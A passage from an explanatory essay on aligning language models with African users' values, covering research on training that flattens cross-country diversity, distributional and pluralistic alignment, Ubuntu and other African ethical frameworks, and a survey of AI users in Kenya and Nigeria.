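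They used this score to measure both accuracy and diversity. Accuracy is the similarity between a model's response and the real person's. Diversity is 1 minus the similarity between the model's responses for people from two different countries. If the model picks option 1 of 4 for a Nigerian and option 3 for an Australian, the answers are two steps apart out of a possible three, so the diversity is 2/3, or 67 out of 100. If it picks option 1 for both, the diversity is 0.

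| | Real people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50% | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% |
| Different options chosen per question | 3.6 | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 |

Training made every model more accurate, by up to 11.9 points, but nearly eliminated the differences between its simulated Nigerians and Australians. The bottom row shows that disagreement within the simulated population also disappeared. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of real respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

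Training that moves a model closer to the average respondent can also move it away from particular people. For one Nigerian persona, accuracy fell in every model family after training. In the worst case, a Qwen model, it fell from 51.5 to 37.6. This is a single example, which Zhang and colleagues chose to make their point.

The flattening may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues trained on individual answers from only 20 people per country. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small Llama model directly on the percentages from American polls, so the correct answer to a question was the full split, such as 54/34/8/4. On questions the model hadn't seen, its average distance from the public, measured in steps along the answer scale, fell from 0.22 to 0.13. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of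 its ability to write creatively as a side effect. Jo's method would suit Afrobarometer's data well, though it wouldn't help the dissenting user, who would still get a single answer drawn from the distribution.

Companies could also change who rates a model's answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender. When several people rated the same reply, they disagreed roughly 85% of the time. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

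Ali and colleagues found that how they handled disagreement between raters mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict. If two Americans and one Kenyan rate each reply, a majority vote discards the Kenyan's rating whenever both Americans disagree with it. But the study recruited nobody in Africa, and less toxic replies aren't necessarily closer to Kenyan values, so it remains a reasonable guess that training on every rating would benefit African users.

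### Ubuntu and other African proposals

All three of Sorensen's aims start from answers that individuals give, whereas the best-known African alternative, Ubuntu, starts from relationships. Ubuntu is an ethical outlook from southern Africa, often summed up in the Zulu saying "umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu" ("a person is a person through other people"). In this outlook, whether an action is right depends on how it affects the ties between people. Sabelo Mhlambi, who proposed Ubuntu as a framework for governing AI in 2020, objects to basing personhood on individual rationality, which he thinks underlies much of the technology.

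An Ubuntu-minded reply to the question in Nairobi might focus less on whether homosexuality is wrong and more on why the user is asking, who else is affected, and how a family could stay together. That would often be a better conversation than a list of positions, but it wouldn't settle the moral question. People can argue from Ubuntu either that gay relationships disturb the community or that a community denies its gay members' humanity by casting them out. Desmond Tutu, who did more than almost anyone to make Ubuntu known abroad, firmly held the second view.

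A more basic objection is that Ubuntu doesn't represent the whole continent. The word comes from the Nguni languages of southern Africa, and a Muslim in Dakar or an Orthodox Christian in Addis Ababa has no obvious reason to defer to it. Communal ideas are common in other African traditions, but African philosophers disagree about what they imply. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the community priority over the individual, while Kwame Gyekye of Ghana replied that African thought leaves more room for individual rights than Menkiti allowed. A company that used Ubuntu to build "African values" into a model would repeat the mistake of treating Africa as one place, though with better intentions. It could avoid this by offering Ubuntu as one of the perspectives a user can ask for.

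Other proposals concern who makes the decisions. Smart and colleagues, whose group includes researchers from Namibia and Nigeria, want companies to work with the people who speak a language before collecting data in it, and to give them a say in how the technology develops. They worry that gathering text from formerly colonised peoples without involving them in this way would repeat older kinds of extraction. Testimony Akinkunmi, a compliance specialist quoted by ITWeb Africa, says that a terms-of-service agreement "drafted in California or Stockholm" is often what governs AI in most African countries now. Participation could give Kenyans some influence over whether a model lectures about homosexuality, lists the arguments or stays out of the debate, though they would still disagree about the issue itself.

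### What users in Kenya and Nigeria report

In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about what they call "alignment debt", the extra work it takes to make AI systems useful. They could classify the answers of 385 people.

| Kind of problem | Example | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | The system misreads an accent or assumes Western norms | 51.9% |
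| Infrastructural | Mobile data is expensive, or the connection drops | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | Answers are unreliable or locally irrelevant | 33.8% |
| Interaction | The user has to learn special ways of prompting | 14.0% |

About half therefore report some cultural or linguistic misfit, but the category is too broad to show how many object to a model's values. It includes stereotypes and a judgmental tone, but also trouble with dialects or with switching languages mid-sentence. Someone may be happy with a model's views on divorce and still report a misfit because they have to rewrite their questions in textbook English.

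The two countries differed in their infrastructure and interaction problems, which is one more reason to distrust solutions meant for Africa as a whole. People who had encountered unreliable answers were more likely to check the system's answers (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others). Checking takes time and mobile data, and it works better for a date or a dosage than for a moral judgment, because a user in Nairobi can't use a reference book to find out whether an answer about right and wrong was fair.

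The survey covered only AI users, so it left out people kept from using AI by cost or language. Oyemike and colleagues want designers to use culturally grounded data, build interfaces that cope with slow connections, and show more clearly how reliable an answer is. A model would address more of the respondents' complaints by presenting the debate about China fairly, in the mix of languages people in Accra use and with sources they could open on a cheap phone, than by being retrained to give the average Ghanaian's opinion.
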